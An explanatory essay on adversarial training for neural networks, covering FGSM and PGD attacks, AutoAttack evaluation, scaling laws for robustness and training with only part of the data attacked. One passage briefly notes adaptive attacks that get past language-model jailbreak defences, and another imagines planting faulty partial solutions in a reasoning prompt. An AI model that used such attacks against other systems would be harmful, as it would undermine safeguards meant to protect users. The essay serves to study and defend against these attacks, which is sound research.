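# Does adversarial training produce durable robustness and reasoning in neural networks?

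## What is adversarial training, and what would make its effect durable?

Adversarial training is a method for making neural networks harder to fool. During training, an algorithm searches for small changes to the inputs that cause the network to err, and the network then trains on the changed inputs with the correct answers. Researchers developed the method for image classifiers after finding that networks that label ordinary photographs well will mislabel a photograph after changes to its pixels that are too small to see. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) reduced the computation required enough to make the method practical.

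It is less clear whether the resistance lasts. It might fail when attackers search harder, when they try a kind of attack that training did not cover, or when developers train the network further for another purpose. Robustness is durable if it holds in all three cases.

### Adversarial examples and threat models

A perturbation is a deliberate change to an input that leaves the correct answer unchanged. For example, a photograph of a cat with some pixels slightly darkened still shows a cat. If the change makes the model classify it as a dog, the perturbed photograph is an adversarial example.

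Testing a claim of robustness requires a threat model, which states which changes count. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides a threat model into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the official taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST, uses much the same division. An attacker's goal may be any wrong answer or a particular one, such as "harmless" for a piece of malware. For images, the usual limit on capability is ε (epsilon), the most that any single pixel value may change.

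An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box access, where the attacker has the whole model and its defences, to black-box access, where the attacker can at most send inputs and look at outputs. Carlini and colleagues advise defenders to assume that the attacker knows everything about the defence, an old rule from cryptography. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) argues that white-box access also gives the most accurate estimate of robustness, because it permits the strongest attacks.

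The attack success rate, the fraction of attempts in which an attack makes the model fail, is therefore meaningful only within one threat model. *Physical AI* (2026) warns against comparing these rates across threat models. The pixel limit is also narrow. Carlini and colleagues concede that it matches real threats poorly, but defend it by arguing that a model that fails even this test will almost certainly fail more realistic ones.

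### An adversarial example worked by hand

Suppose a classifier has three inputs with weights (1, −2, 0.5). It multiplies each input by its weight, adds the products to get a score, and answers "yes" if the score is positive. For the input (0.5, 0.2, 0.4), the score is 0.5 − 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.3, so it answers "yes", which we'll assume is correct.

An attacker may change each input by at most 0.1. To reduce the score, they lower the two inputs with positive weights and raise the one with the negative weight, which gives (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). Each change lowers the score by 0.1 times the size of that input's weight, so the total drop is 0.1 × (1 + 2 + 0.5) = 0.35. The new score is −0.05, so the answer changes to no.

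Goodfellow and colleagues used this arithmetic to explain why images are so vulnerable. With n inputs and weights of average size m, the largest possible shift in the score is ε × m × n, which grows with the number of inputs even though no input moves by more than ε. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs. If the average weight is 0.01 and each pixel value can move by 8/255, about 3% of its range, the score can move by about 0.96. Random noise of the same size shifts the score far less because its effects mostly cancel out.

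The linear argument only partly explains adversarial examples in deep networks, although the attack it inspired still works. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the argument's assumption that a network behaves linearly between an image and its adversarial version, and found it false. The networks were less linear in the adversarial direction than in random ones.

### The objective, and one training step

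That attack is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. It starts from the loss L, a number that measures how wrong the network's output is, and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives the direction in which each pixel would have to move to make the loss larger. It then moves every pixel by the full ε in that direction:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the input, y the correct answer, θ (theta) the network's weights and δ (delta) the perturbation. On the three-input classifier FGSM finds exactly the perturbation above. On a deep network the gradient changes as the input moves, so one large step can miss. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes several smaller steps of size α, recomputes the gradient after each, and clips any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value back to the limit:

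δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x + δ, y)), −ε, ε)

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the whole enterprise as a single problem with two layers:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ, with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε, of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

For a given example and set of weights, the inner maximum is the highest loss an attacker can cause with an allowed perturbation. In the outer minimum, the trainer chooses weights to keep this worst-case loss low on average. The formula is appealing because if the worst-case loss were close to zero everywhere, no attack inside the threat model could succeed, including attacks nobody has invented yet. In practice, nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, and PGD only approximates it.

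Each step of adversarial training perturbs a photograph and then updates the network's weights. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues let the attack change each pixel value (from 0 to 255) by up to 8. The attack started at a random point within that limit and took seven steps of size 2. The weights then moved slightly in the direction that lowered the loss, as in ordinary training, but the loss was calculated on the perturbed photograph with its correct label.

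After the attack, the small classifier's input is (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) and its score is −0.05, but the correct answer is still yes. With the usual logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−score)), and a learning rate of 1 (large, but it keeps the arithmetic short), the update raises each weight by 0.51 times its input, giving new weights of roughly (1.21, −1.85, 0.65). The original input now scores 0.49. The worst perturbation lowers that by 0.1 × 3.71 = 0.37, to 0.12, which is still a yes. For a classifier this simple, Goodfellow and colleagues derived a formula for the inner maximum. It is the loss after subtracting ε times the sum of the absolute weights from the score of the correct answer. Large weights therefore increase this loss unless they raise the score by at least as much as the subtracted term.

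Each weight update treats the perturbation as fixed, although changing the weights would also change the best perturbation. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, justifies this when the loss is smooth and the attack has found the true maximum. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that neither condition holds for these networks, but they defend the method on the empirical grounds that the loss on adversarial examples still fell steadily during training.

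Adversarial training takes much more computation than ordinary training. Each attack step needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, about as much computation as an ordinary weight update. Training with a T-step attack before each update therefore takes about T + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reports that one CIFAR-10 network took 780 minutes to train normally and 5,418 minutes with a seven-step attack, about seven times as long rather than the estimated eight. The paper's shortcut uses the same backward pass to update both the weights and the perturbation, and it trained a similarly robust network in 785 minutes.

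Developers also choose the attacked share, the fraction of training examples for which they make adversarial versions. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the losses on clean and perturbed inputs. Mądry and colleagues trained only on perturbed inputs, an attacked share of 100%.

### Why a weak attack flatters a model

Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered inputs. Robust accuracy is accuracy on inputs perturbed by a stated attack within a stated threat model, and the name of the attack is an essential part of the figure. Mądry and colleagues trained one large network on CIFAR-10 in three ways and got these results:

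| Training inputs | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| FGSM perturbations | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD perturbations | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

PGD broke the middle network on every image, although the network looked robust under FGSM and both attacks had the same pixel limit. Its FGSM score is even higher than its clean score, which is a warning sign. The network had learned to recognise the narrow set of perturbations that FGSM produces. Early successes should be discounted because they relied on the same test. Goodfellow and colleagues cut the error of a network for handwritten digits from 89.4% to 17.9%, while training on random noise left it at 86.2% or higher, but they measured these errors only with FGSM.

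True robust accuracy is the share of images that a network classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. An attack tries only a few of the enormous number of possible perturbations, so when it fails, a better search might still succeed. Robust accuracy measured with an attack is therefore an upper bound on the true value, and a weaker attack gives a looser bound. For example, the PGD-trained network in the table kept 50.0% accuracy against seven attack steps and 45.8% against twenty.

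Adversarial training that uses little compute can still work if the attack has some variety. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, found that FGSM training from an unperturbed start gave 85.18% clean accuracy but 0.00% under PGD, a collapse they named catastrophic overfitting. Starting the single step from a random point raised accuracy under PGD to 44.01%. But a step size of twice ε, the per-pixel perturbation limit, brought it back to 0.00%, and *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) reports that random starts do not prevent the collapse for larger ε.

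### AutoAttack

If every team picks its own attack, every team can pick one that its defence happens to survive, and need not be dishonest to do so. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, proposed a fixed battery, AutoAttack, with no settings to tune. It combines four attacks:

- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size
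- the same algorithm with a different loss function
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and searches at random, guided by the network's outputs

An image counts as correctly classified only if all four fail on it.

The attacks differ because a single attack can miss adversarial examples. When a network's outputs are very large, the usual loss can be almost perfectly flat around an image, so the gradient vanishes and PGD has no direction to follow, even though adversarial examples are as plentiful as before. This is called gradient masking. One model in Croce and Hein's survey scored 79.67% against the first attack but 40.22% against all four together, and another dropped from 89.48% to 0.00%.

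Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. Robust accuracy was lower than originally reported for all but one of them, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. The network of Mądry and colleagues held up comparatively well, at 44.04% against the 47.04% they list as its reported figure. The best CIFAR-10 model in the same survey, trained with additional data, reached 59.53%, and later work has improved on that.

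AutoAttack became a common test of robustness. By 2022 the public leaderboard RobustBench listed AutoAttack accuracy for more than 120 defended models, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). Croce and Hein themselves proposed it as a minimum test, and I think they were right, because a good result is only provisional evidence of robustness, even though a bad one is decisive. AutoAttack is a fixed set of attacks, so it cannot include an adaptive attack, which someone designs after studying the particular defence. Carlini and colleagues consider adaptive attacks the most important part of any evaluation. They matter for language models too. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports adaptive attacks that get past defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that lead a model to break its rules.

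### Three tests of durability

In **a stronger attack of the same kind**, the threat model stays the same but the attacker searches harder, with more steps, more starting points or a better loss function. A defence that fails against this attack was never as robust as its developers claimed. The FGSM-trained network in the table fails completely, while the PGD-trained network loses a few points.

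**An unfamiliar attack** makes changes that training did not cover, such as larger ones, or ones limited by a different measure of distance. Carlini and colleagues argue that a successful attack of this kind does not refute a defence, which made no promise about such changes, but does show how useful the defence would be in practice. Mądry and colleagues tested their digit classifier this way, having trained it against changes limited at each pixel. When they limited the overall size of the perturbation instead, PGD found almost no adversarial examples, even when the changes were big enough to alter which digit a person would see. PGD had overstated the network's robustness. An attack that does not use gradients showed that the network was much more brittle, though still sturdier than an ordinary one. A test with an unfamiliar attack therefore means little unless the attack is also strong.

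**Further training.** Developers usually fine-tune a model, which means training it further on new data for a new task. The new objective may not include perturbations, in which case nothing keeps the weights in the region that adversarial training found. A fair test measures robust accuracy before and after fine-tuning, under the same threat model, with perturbations recomputed for the new weights, because the old ones can be harmless to a changed network. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified 86.0% of images correctly when seven-step perturbations were computed for an ordinarily trained copy, but 50.0% when they were computed for the network itself.

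### What robust reasoning would mean

Language models often do better on hard problems when they write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before the answer. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) describes how to elicit a chain of thought by prompting. When the prompt includes a few problems with fully explained solutions, the model explains its own solution too. Developers now also train models directly to do this. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a model writes solutions to problems that a program can check, such as sums or coding tasks with tests, and training makes the solutions that end in a correct answer more likely. Because the reward depends only on the final answer, a solution with a faulty step still receives the full reward if its answer is correct.

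Suppose a baker sells 12 loaves at 3 euros each, and a model is asked how much money he takes in. An attacker might add that the baker is 40 years old, or give the model a half-written solution containing the error "12 × 3 = 38". Both are perturbations because the correct answer is still 36, and a robust reasoner would reach it both times. But it could not simply ignore everything unexpected, because some additions change the answer. If the extra sentence announced a discount of 1 euro a loaf, the correct answer would be 24.

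This makes the threat model harder to specify than for images. Sentences have no equivalent of the image bound ε, so someone has to check that each change leaves the correct answer the same. A correct final answer is also weaker evidence of sound reasoning than it looks. Mucsányi and colleagues distinguish what a model predicts from how it reaches that prediction, and a model could learn to ignore inserted sentences because of a quirk in how they were written. It would then handle perturbations like those in its training but fail when an attacker changed the style.

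## How much robustness do more data, larger models and more compute buy?

Researchers still test CIFAR-10 networks under the threat model of 2017, with white-box access and a limit of 8 out of 255 per pixel value. That makes networks from different years comparable, and the leaderboard RobustBench lists their accuracy under AutoAttack. These entries were among the best of their time:

| Year | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy | Training images beyond CIFAR-10 |
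|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 44.04% | 87.14% | none |
| 2019 | 59.53% | 89.69% | additional photographs |
| 2020 | 65.87% | 91.10% | additional photographs |
| 2023 | 71.07% | 93.27% | 50 million synthetic |
| 2024 | 73.71% | 93.68% | 300 million synthetic |

The first row is the network of Mądry and colleagues, and the 71.07% is from Peng and colleagues. The 2024 network comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). Robust accuracy rose by 15 points in the first two years and by 14 in the next five, and the 2024 record still stood in May 2026. I wouldn't read too much into this, because records also stop improving when researchers turn to other problems.

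A later entry that added a component to the 2024 network seemed to do better, scoring 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to the new component cut that to 73.10%. With the same component added, Peng and colleagues' network scored 72.08% at first and 68.94% under the adapted attack, below the 71.07% listed for the network without it.

*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, generally excludes from its leaderboard defences that behave randomly, run an optimisation loop before answering, or leave the attacker with zero gradients. Such defences often obstruct the attack without making the network more robust. The remaining entries mostly use adversarial training with more data, larger networks and better recipes. Because these all changed together, the leaderboard doesn't show how much each one contributed.

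### Two attempts to fit a curve

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10 to find out what compute alone contributes. They used four sizes of WideResNet, the usual architecture for this problem, with 36 to 266 million weights. They also varied the number of attack steps (from 1 to 10), the loss function, the activation function and the length of training, and either added a million synthetic images or did not. Then they sorted the runs into 19 bands by training compute, took the best AutoAttack accuracy in each band, and fitted a power law:

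accuracy = 50.86 × compute^0.01

The constant depends on the unit of compute, so the exponent is more informative. With an exponent of 0.01, ten times the compute multiplies accuracy by 10^0.01, or about 1.023. A network at 60% accuracy would gain 1.4 percentage points, and reaching 70% would take nearly seven tenfold increases in compute. These numbers are rough because the published exponent has only one significant digit. The fit is also loose, explaining 76% of the variation. Carbon emissions rose almost in proportion to compute, with an exponent of 0.95.

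The height of this curve is open to doubt because Debenedetti and colleagues could not reproduce a published result. One of their setups copied a recipe with a reported accuracy of 63.58% but reached only 59.92%, even after they carefully checked their code and settings. Their best network reached 60.14%. On their curve, closing the gap between the reported and reproduced results would take several hundred times more compute. So unidentified details of training mattered more than the entire hundredfold range of compute they tested. They also found that accuracy improved considerably faster with compute when training included synthetic images.

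Bartoldson and colleagues took up that last point and made the data part of the formula. They trained WideResNets of 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million synthetic images, showing each image essentially once. The images came from seven generators of different quality. Their measure of quality was FID, a distance between the statistics of synthetic and real images, for which lower is better and zero would be a perfect match. They fitted several formulas to the loss on attacked test images. One of them, for perfect synthetic data, is

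loss = 6.69 / N^0.24 + 9.89 / D^0.23 + 0.48

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data grow. Neither affects the 0.48. A second fitted line converts loss to accuracy: accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss. With unlimited weights and unlimited perfect data the loss is 0.48, and accuracy stops at about 90%.

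With imperfect images as good as the best generator's, the part of the loss that scale can't remove rises from 0.48 to about 0.56, which lowers the ceiling to about 84%. The record network has 366 million weights and trained on 500 million images, counting repeats. For that network, the formula adds about 0.06 for limited size and 0.08 for limited data to the fixed 0.56. The total converts to an accuracy of about 74%, close to the measured 73.71%, although the formula came from smaller training runs. With ten times the weights and ten times the images, and so a hundred times the compute, the formula gives an accuracy of about 78%.

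Debenedetti and colleagues' curve gives about 77% for the same hundredfold increase, so the two studies roughly agree over that range, though they aren't fully independent because they share an author and an architecture. They disagree beyond it. A power law in accuracy would eventually pass 100%, so only the formula with a fixed term could be right in the long run.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that human-level accuracy on this benchmark would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, even with unlimited CIFAR-10 data. That would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best graphics processors available in 2024, and is several hundred million times the compute their record network used. The estimate assumes that nobody finds a better method, but their own results show that a better method can help. They calculated that the previous record-holders had trained too large a network on too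 few images. A network less than a third of the size, trained with the same compute, scored 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the larger one. Neither study varied the attacked share, which also has diminishing returns.

### What people see in the attacked images

A ceiling of 90% could be an artefact of the formula. To check, Bartoldson and colleagues took the attacked versions of the 2,629 test images (out of 10,000) that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and GPT-4, a multimodal language model that OpenAI released in 2023, then tried to classify them.

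The three people were right on about 64% of these images on average, roughly 25 points below their accuracy on the clean versions. If they and GPT-4 would also have been right on all 7,371 images that the network classified correctly, the people's overall accuracy would be 90.46% and GPT-4's would be 85.31%.

Many of the attacked images no longer looked like the object they were labelled as. AutoAttack had changed one image of a horse so much that people disagreed with the label "horse". Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if at least two of the four labellers labelled it correctly, or if one did with high confidence. By that rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. For 39% of the invalid images, the network chose the same wrong label as most of the people.

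This is a flaw in the benchmark more than in the network. In 32-by-32-pixel images, changing pixel values by up to 8 out of 255 can change the correct label. A network is then scored as correct for giving the original label to an image that now looks like something else. Without the invalid images, the record network scores 79.49% and the human estimate rises to 96.46%, so bad labels do not explain the remaining gap of about 17 points.

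The close match between the formula's 90% and the human 90.46% is weaker support than it looks. The human figure comes from three people who knew the project, and the assumption about the other 7,371 images can only raise it. The figure also depends on which network AutoAttack attacked. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which images made against robust networks fooled people more easily than images made against ordinary ones, so a better network might lead to a lower human score. Nobody designed these images to fool people, and an attacker who could search for a person's mistakes the way PGD searches for a network's might fool people much more often.

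### Robust learning can need many more examples

Ordinary networks learn to classify clean photographs very well from CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images alone, but adversarial training needs more. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) explains why, using a model of data simple enough to analyse exactly.

Each input is a list of d numbers and belongs to one of two classes. Inputs in one class scatter randomly around a fixed list θ, and inputs in the other scatter around −θ. The entries of θ have a typical size of 1, and the scatter has a standard deviation of up to a small constant times d^(1/4). When d is large, the noise in any single number can therefore be much larger than the signal.

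One labelled example is enough to classify clean inputs with at most 1% error. The learner uses the example as the weights of a linear classifier, reversing the signs if it came from the second class. On a new input, the signal in all d numbers adds up to about d, while the noise mostly cancels and leaves a remainder that is small compared with d.

An attacker who may change each number by ε can shift the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, as in the three-input classifier. Here the weights are a copy of one noisy example, so each has a size of about d^(1/4) instead of 1. The attacker's shift is then about ε × d^(5/4), which exceeds the signal d when d is large. Averaging over n examples divides the noise in the weights by √n, so the signal exceeds the attacker's shift once n is larger than about ε² × √d.

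Ignoring constants, the robust classifier needs √d times as many examples. √d is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image, which has d = 3,072 numbers, and about 388 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels.

A better learning algorithm can't avoid most of this need for extra data. Schmidt and colleagues proved that with fewer than about ε² × √d / log d examples, any learning algorithm has a robust error close to one half, which is no better than always giving the same answer. This holds for any model size and any amount of compute. If real images resembled the data in this proof, a developer with too few examples could not make a model robust by adding hardware.

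But they may not resemble it, and Schmidt and colleagues show that the need for extra data depends on the kind of data. In their second model, every number is either +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds each number to the nearer of +1 and −1 does not, because rounding erases any perturbation smaller than 1. Handwritten digits are close to this case, since most of their pixels are nearly black or nearly white. That would explain why researchers reached about 90% robust accuracy on digits when the best CIFAR-10 network was at 47%.

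The scaling results loosely fit the theory. The record network was trained on 6,000 times as many distinct synthetic images as CIFAR-10 has training photographs. Nobody has shown that the √d in Schmidt and colleagues' model predicts how many examples are needed for real photographs. Bartoldson and colleagues' formula also has a floor that more examples of the same quality can't lower.

### Robust overfitting

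Schmidt and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network that classified its training images almost perfectly, even under attack. Its accuracy on attacked test images was 47%. The network had enough capacity to be robust on its training images, but most of that robustness did not carry over to new ones.

In robust overfitting, robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising as training goes on, while robust accuracy on test images peaks and then falls. Rice, Wong and Kolter documented the pattern in *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2020). It surprised people because ordinary image classifiers can usually keep training long after they fit their data without getting worse on the test set.

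The simple remedy is to stop training early and keep the weights from when robustness peaked. RobustBench lists a network from that 2020 paper at 53.42%, nine points above Mądry and colleagues' network, but it is also twice as wide, so early stopping doesn't explain the whole difference. Debenedetti and colleagues also stopped early, but they chose the stopping point by attacking some of the test images, which will have inflated their results slightly.

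A network can memorise how to resist perturbations of a photograph that it sees 200 times, but not of one that it sees once. Fresh data reduce this memorisation, which is one plausible reason why synthetic images help so much. Consistent with this, Debenedetti and colleagues found that the choice of loss function and the averaging of weights during training made a large difference without synthetic data. With synthetic data, these choices mattered less and network size mattered more.

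### When adversarial training backfires

Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, by about eight points for Mądry and colleagues' large network. In *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019), Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues asked whether this loss is unavoidable or caused by too little data. They built a problem where the perfect predictor is both accurate and robust, and where training can't get stuck in a bad solution.

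In their problem, almost all inputs are whole numbers, and the correct output equals the input, plus a little noise. A perturbation moves an input slightly up or down without changing the correct output. The perfect predictor therefore looks like a staircase, flat around each whole number and rising in between.

With few examples, ordinary training draws a straight line through them. The line is right on whole numbers missing from the training set, and although it is wrong on perturbed inputs, these are rare. Adversarial training has to make the curve level around each example, but most of the steps have no example in the training set. If the examples include 3 and 7 but nothing in between, a smooth curve that is level at both passes through about 3.6 at x = 4, where the correct answer is 4.

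In the simulations, models adversarially trained on 40 examples did worse on clean inputs than ordinarily trained ones. With 25,000 examples they did better, because the data then included every step. Raghunathan and colleagues saw part of the same pattern on CIFAR-10, where the difference in clean error between the two kinds of training shrank as they trained on larger subsets. They extrapolated that it would disappear with enough data.

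Leaderboard results have since partly confirmed this. Clean accuracy rose from 87.14% to 93.68% as robust accuracy improved, and an ordinarily trained WideResNet on the same list has 94.78%. The best ordinarily trained networks are close to 100%, though, so some of the loss in clean accuracy remains.

Robust self-training avoids the expense of labelling new data by hand. An ordinarily trained model labels the additional inputs, and adversarial training then uses those labels. In the staircase problem, 1,000 unlabelled points removed most of the harm. The harm also depends on the problem. When Raghunathan and colleagues made the staircase flat, so that the robust solution was also the simplest one, adversarial training helped at every sample size. Adversarial training also lowered clean error on handwritten digits, most when there were few examples.

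Adversarial training can lower robust accuracy, which it is meant to improve, when training data is scarce. *Why Adversarial Training Can Hurt Robust Accuracy* (Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang, ICLR 2023) describes such cases for directed attacks, which are aimed entirely at weakening the information that identifies the class, for example by masking part of the object. If a classifier has one informative input and thousands of irrelevant ones, training on attacked examples shrinks the informative input. The classifier then gives more weight to the irrelevant inputs, which happen to match the labels in a small training set. Those matches don't hold on new data, so the classifier is less robust than if it had trained on clean examples. With enough data, the coincidences average out and adversarial training helps again.

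### Scale without adversarial training

Developers of large vision models seldom train them adversarially, so it matters whether size and data alone make a model robust. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) compared 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The models were trained with supervised, self-supervised or contrastive methods, none of which involves adversarial examples. In a separate experiment, not included in the scaling results, they fine-tuned three more networks on images with geometric masks.

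The fitted line for data was

attack success rate = 55.53 − 3.16 × log₁₀(number of training images)

Ten times the data was associated with an attack success rate 3.2 percentage points lower, and ten times the weights with one 13.4 points lower. But larger models also tended to have more data, with a correlation of 0.59. When both factors were fitted together, the drop was 12.5 points for ten times the weights and only 0.46 for ten times the data. Zimmerli and colleagues defend the simpler fit as a guide to practice, since developers rarely train a huge model on a small dataset. That is reasonable for forecasting, but 3.2 points is too high as an estimate of what the data themselves contribute.

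The choice of training images seems to matter more than their number. DINOv2-G, a self-supervised model from Meta trained on 142 million carefully selected images, had the lowest attack success rate, at 10.3%. Models trained on about 155 times as much data had slightly higher rates.

These numbers aren't comparable to the CIFAR-10 results. The attacks in this study were random colour changes, overlaid shapes, altered objects, blur and similar corruptions, and artistic renderings. None used the model's gradients to find its weak points, and none had a limit on the size of the change. An ordinarily trained network on RobustBench has 0.0% accuracy under AutoAttack. Scale appears to help with disturbances that don't target the model, and Zimmerli and colleagues leave testing whether the trend holds for gradient-based attacks to future work.

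### Are adversarial examples inevitable?

Even if every method levels off, Schmidt and colleagues' lower bound does not show that full robustness is impossible, although it is sometimes read that way. The bound makes adversarial examples unavoidable only for any learner with too few training examples. The same paper proves that about √d times as many are enough, and that on two-valued data a rounding step makes the extra examples unnecessary.

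A geometric argument goes further because it applies however much data the learner had. Suppose the inputs follow a normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each, and a classifier errs on 1% of them. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that, wherever those errors lie, at least 99% of inputs are within 4.65 of an error. With this many dimensions, a typical input is about 55 from the centre, so changing nearly any input by about 8% of that distance can turn it into an error.

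The argument needs three assumptions, and each is doubtful for photographs:

- Inputs have to spread out in all 3,072 directions. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are strongly related, so real images occupy a much thinner region, and the theorem says little about distances within it.
- The error rate has to stay well above zero. In Schmidt and colleagues' first model the two classes lie so far apart, relative to the noise, that a learner with enough examples can make errors extremely rare, and robustness becomes possible.
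- The change must not alter the correct answer. A step of 8% could take an image across the true boundary between two classes, in which case the classifier ought to change its answer.

The third assumption also fails in other arguments. Raghunathan and colleagues point out that two earlier proofs of a conflict between clean and robust accuracy used perturbations that change the best possible answer. Bartoldson and colleagues' conclusion that perfect robustness is impossible on CIFAR-10 applies to the benchmark as people score it now, with hundreds of images whose labels no longer fit.

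I don't think anyone has shown that adversarial examples are inevitable for natural images. People correctly classified about 64% of the attacked images that defeated the best network, so most of those images still contained enough information for a correct answer. There is much better evidence for a practical limit, since present methods would need an impractical amount of compute to extract that information.

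## Why do gains flatten as a larger share of the training data is attacked?

Adversarial training is slow because the attack runs on every training image, so attacking fewer images would save much of the time. *On Adversarial Training Without Perturbing All Examples* (Losch, Omran and colleagues, 2024) measured how much robustness would be lost. On CIFAR-10, attacking a tenth of the images gave about three quarters of the robust accuracy achieved by attacking all of them, and attacking half gave 96% of the robust accuracy achieved by attacking all.

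### Attacking a fixed part of the data

Losch and colleagues divided the training images into two sets before training began. The network trained on both sets, but the attack only ever perturbed images in set A, and those in set B stayed clean throughout. The training objective is to choose weights θ that minimise the average of these losses:

- for an image in A: w_A × [ max over δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]
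- for an image in B: w_B × L(θ, x, y)

The factors w_A and w_B set how much each kind of image counts, and both are normally 1. The objective is the same as that of Mądry and colleagues when A contains every image, and reduces to ordinary training when A is empty.

Earlier methods for attacking fewer images usually picked new ones as training went on, so a network could still eventually train on an attacked version of every image. With a fixed split, it never trains on attacked versions of the images in B. If it resists attacks on images like those in B, it must have learned to do so from A.

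Some splits were by class, for example with all the cats in A and the other nine classes in B. Losch and colleagues split the test images the same way, so they could measure robustness directly on classes they had never attacked during training. Other splits were by individual image, ranked by difficulty. To measure difficulty, they trained an ordinary network and averaged the entropy of its predictions over snapshots from the whole of training. Entropy is high when the network spreads its probability over several classes.

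Losch and colleagues used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar small photographs in 100 classes) and a 200-class subset of ImageNet, a large collection of full-size photographs. For most experiments, they limited the length of the whole perturbation, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. On CIFAR-10 the limit was 0.5, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over 3,072 values, that is about 2.3 out of 255 each, so these accuracies are not comparable with leaderboard figures for a limit of 8 out of 255. They measured robustness with AutoAttack, using 10% of the test images to decide when to stop training and reporting accuracy on the other 90%.

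### One class out of ten

A CIFAR-10 network with no adversarial training had a robust accuracy of practically 0%. These are some of the results from attacking a single class, with the last column averaged from the published figures for each class:

| Attacked class | Robust accuracy on that class | On the other nine | On all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 50% | 37.8% | 38.9% |
| Deer | 84% | 34.2% | 39.2% |
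| Truck | 92% | 21.9% | 28.8% |
| Car | 94% | 17.1% | 24.8% |
| All ten | – | – | 68.7% |

Attacking only the cats, a tenth of the data, gave 38.9% out of a possible 68.7%, which is over half of the effect. Attacking only the cars gave 24.8%, about a third of the effect, and 9.4 of those points came from the cars themselves.

Similarity between classes did not reliably predict how much robustness transferred. A network trained with attacks only on cars classified 35% of attacked trucks correctly, compared with 53% for a network trained with attacks only on cats. Difficulty was a better predictor, as the animal classes, which are harder for ordinary networks to tell apart, generally transferred more robustness than the vehicle classes.

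This robustness was spread unevenly across classes, which the average does not show. Cats gained very little from attacks on other classes. Their robust accuracy was 3% to 12% when the attack targeted any other single class, compared with 41% when it targeted all ten.

Every class was also more robust when it was the only one attacked during training than when all ten were (50% versus 41% for cats). This may be because all the perturbed images in a single-class run have the same label, so the network can learn to favour that label whenever an image looks perturbed. If only cats were attacked, this shortcut would make the network classify attacked images of other classes as cats, so it can't explain why those classes became more robust.

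Transfer also depended on the strength of the attack. Attacking only cats gave 58.0% robust accuracy on the other nine classes when the perturbation limit was halved from 0.5 to 0.25, but 12.0% when the limit was doubled to 1.0. Some of this drop occurs because larger perturbations are harder for any network to resist.

Losch and colleagues then added an eleventh class to CIFAR-10, made up of 2,500 rodent images from CIFAR-100, and attacked only those images. Robust accuracy on the original ten classes rose to 33.3%, although the attacked images made up less than 5% of the training data.

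### From a tenth of the images to all of them

When Losch and colleagues chose individual images from the whole of CIFAR-10, starting with the most difficult, robustness rose faster:

| Attacked share | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 52.1% | 91.9% |
| 20% | 59.1% | 91.2% |
| 30% | 63.3% | 90.5% |
| 50% | 66.3% | 89.4% |
| 80% | 68.7% | 89.4% |
| 100% | 69.0% | 89.2% |

The first 5,000 attacked images added about 10 percentage points per thousand, while the last 25,000 added about 0.1 per thousand. The curves for CIFAR-100 and the ImageNet classes flattened similarly, and on both, attacking half the images worked nearly as well as attacking all of them.

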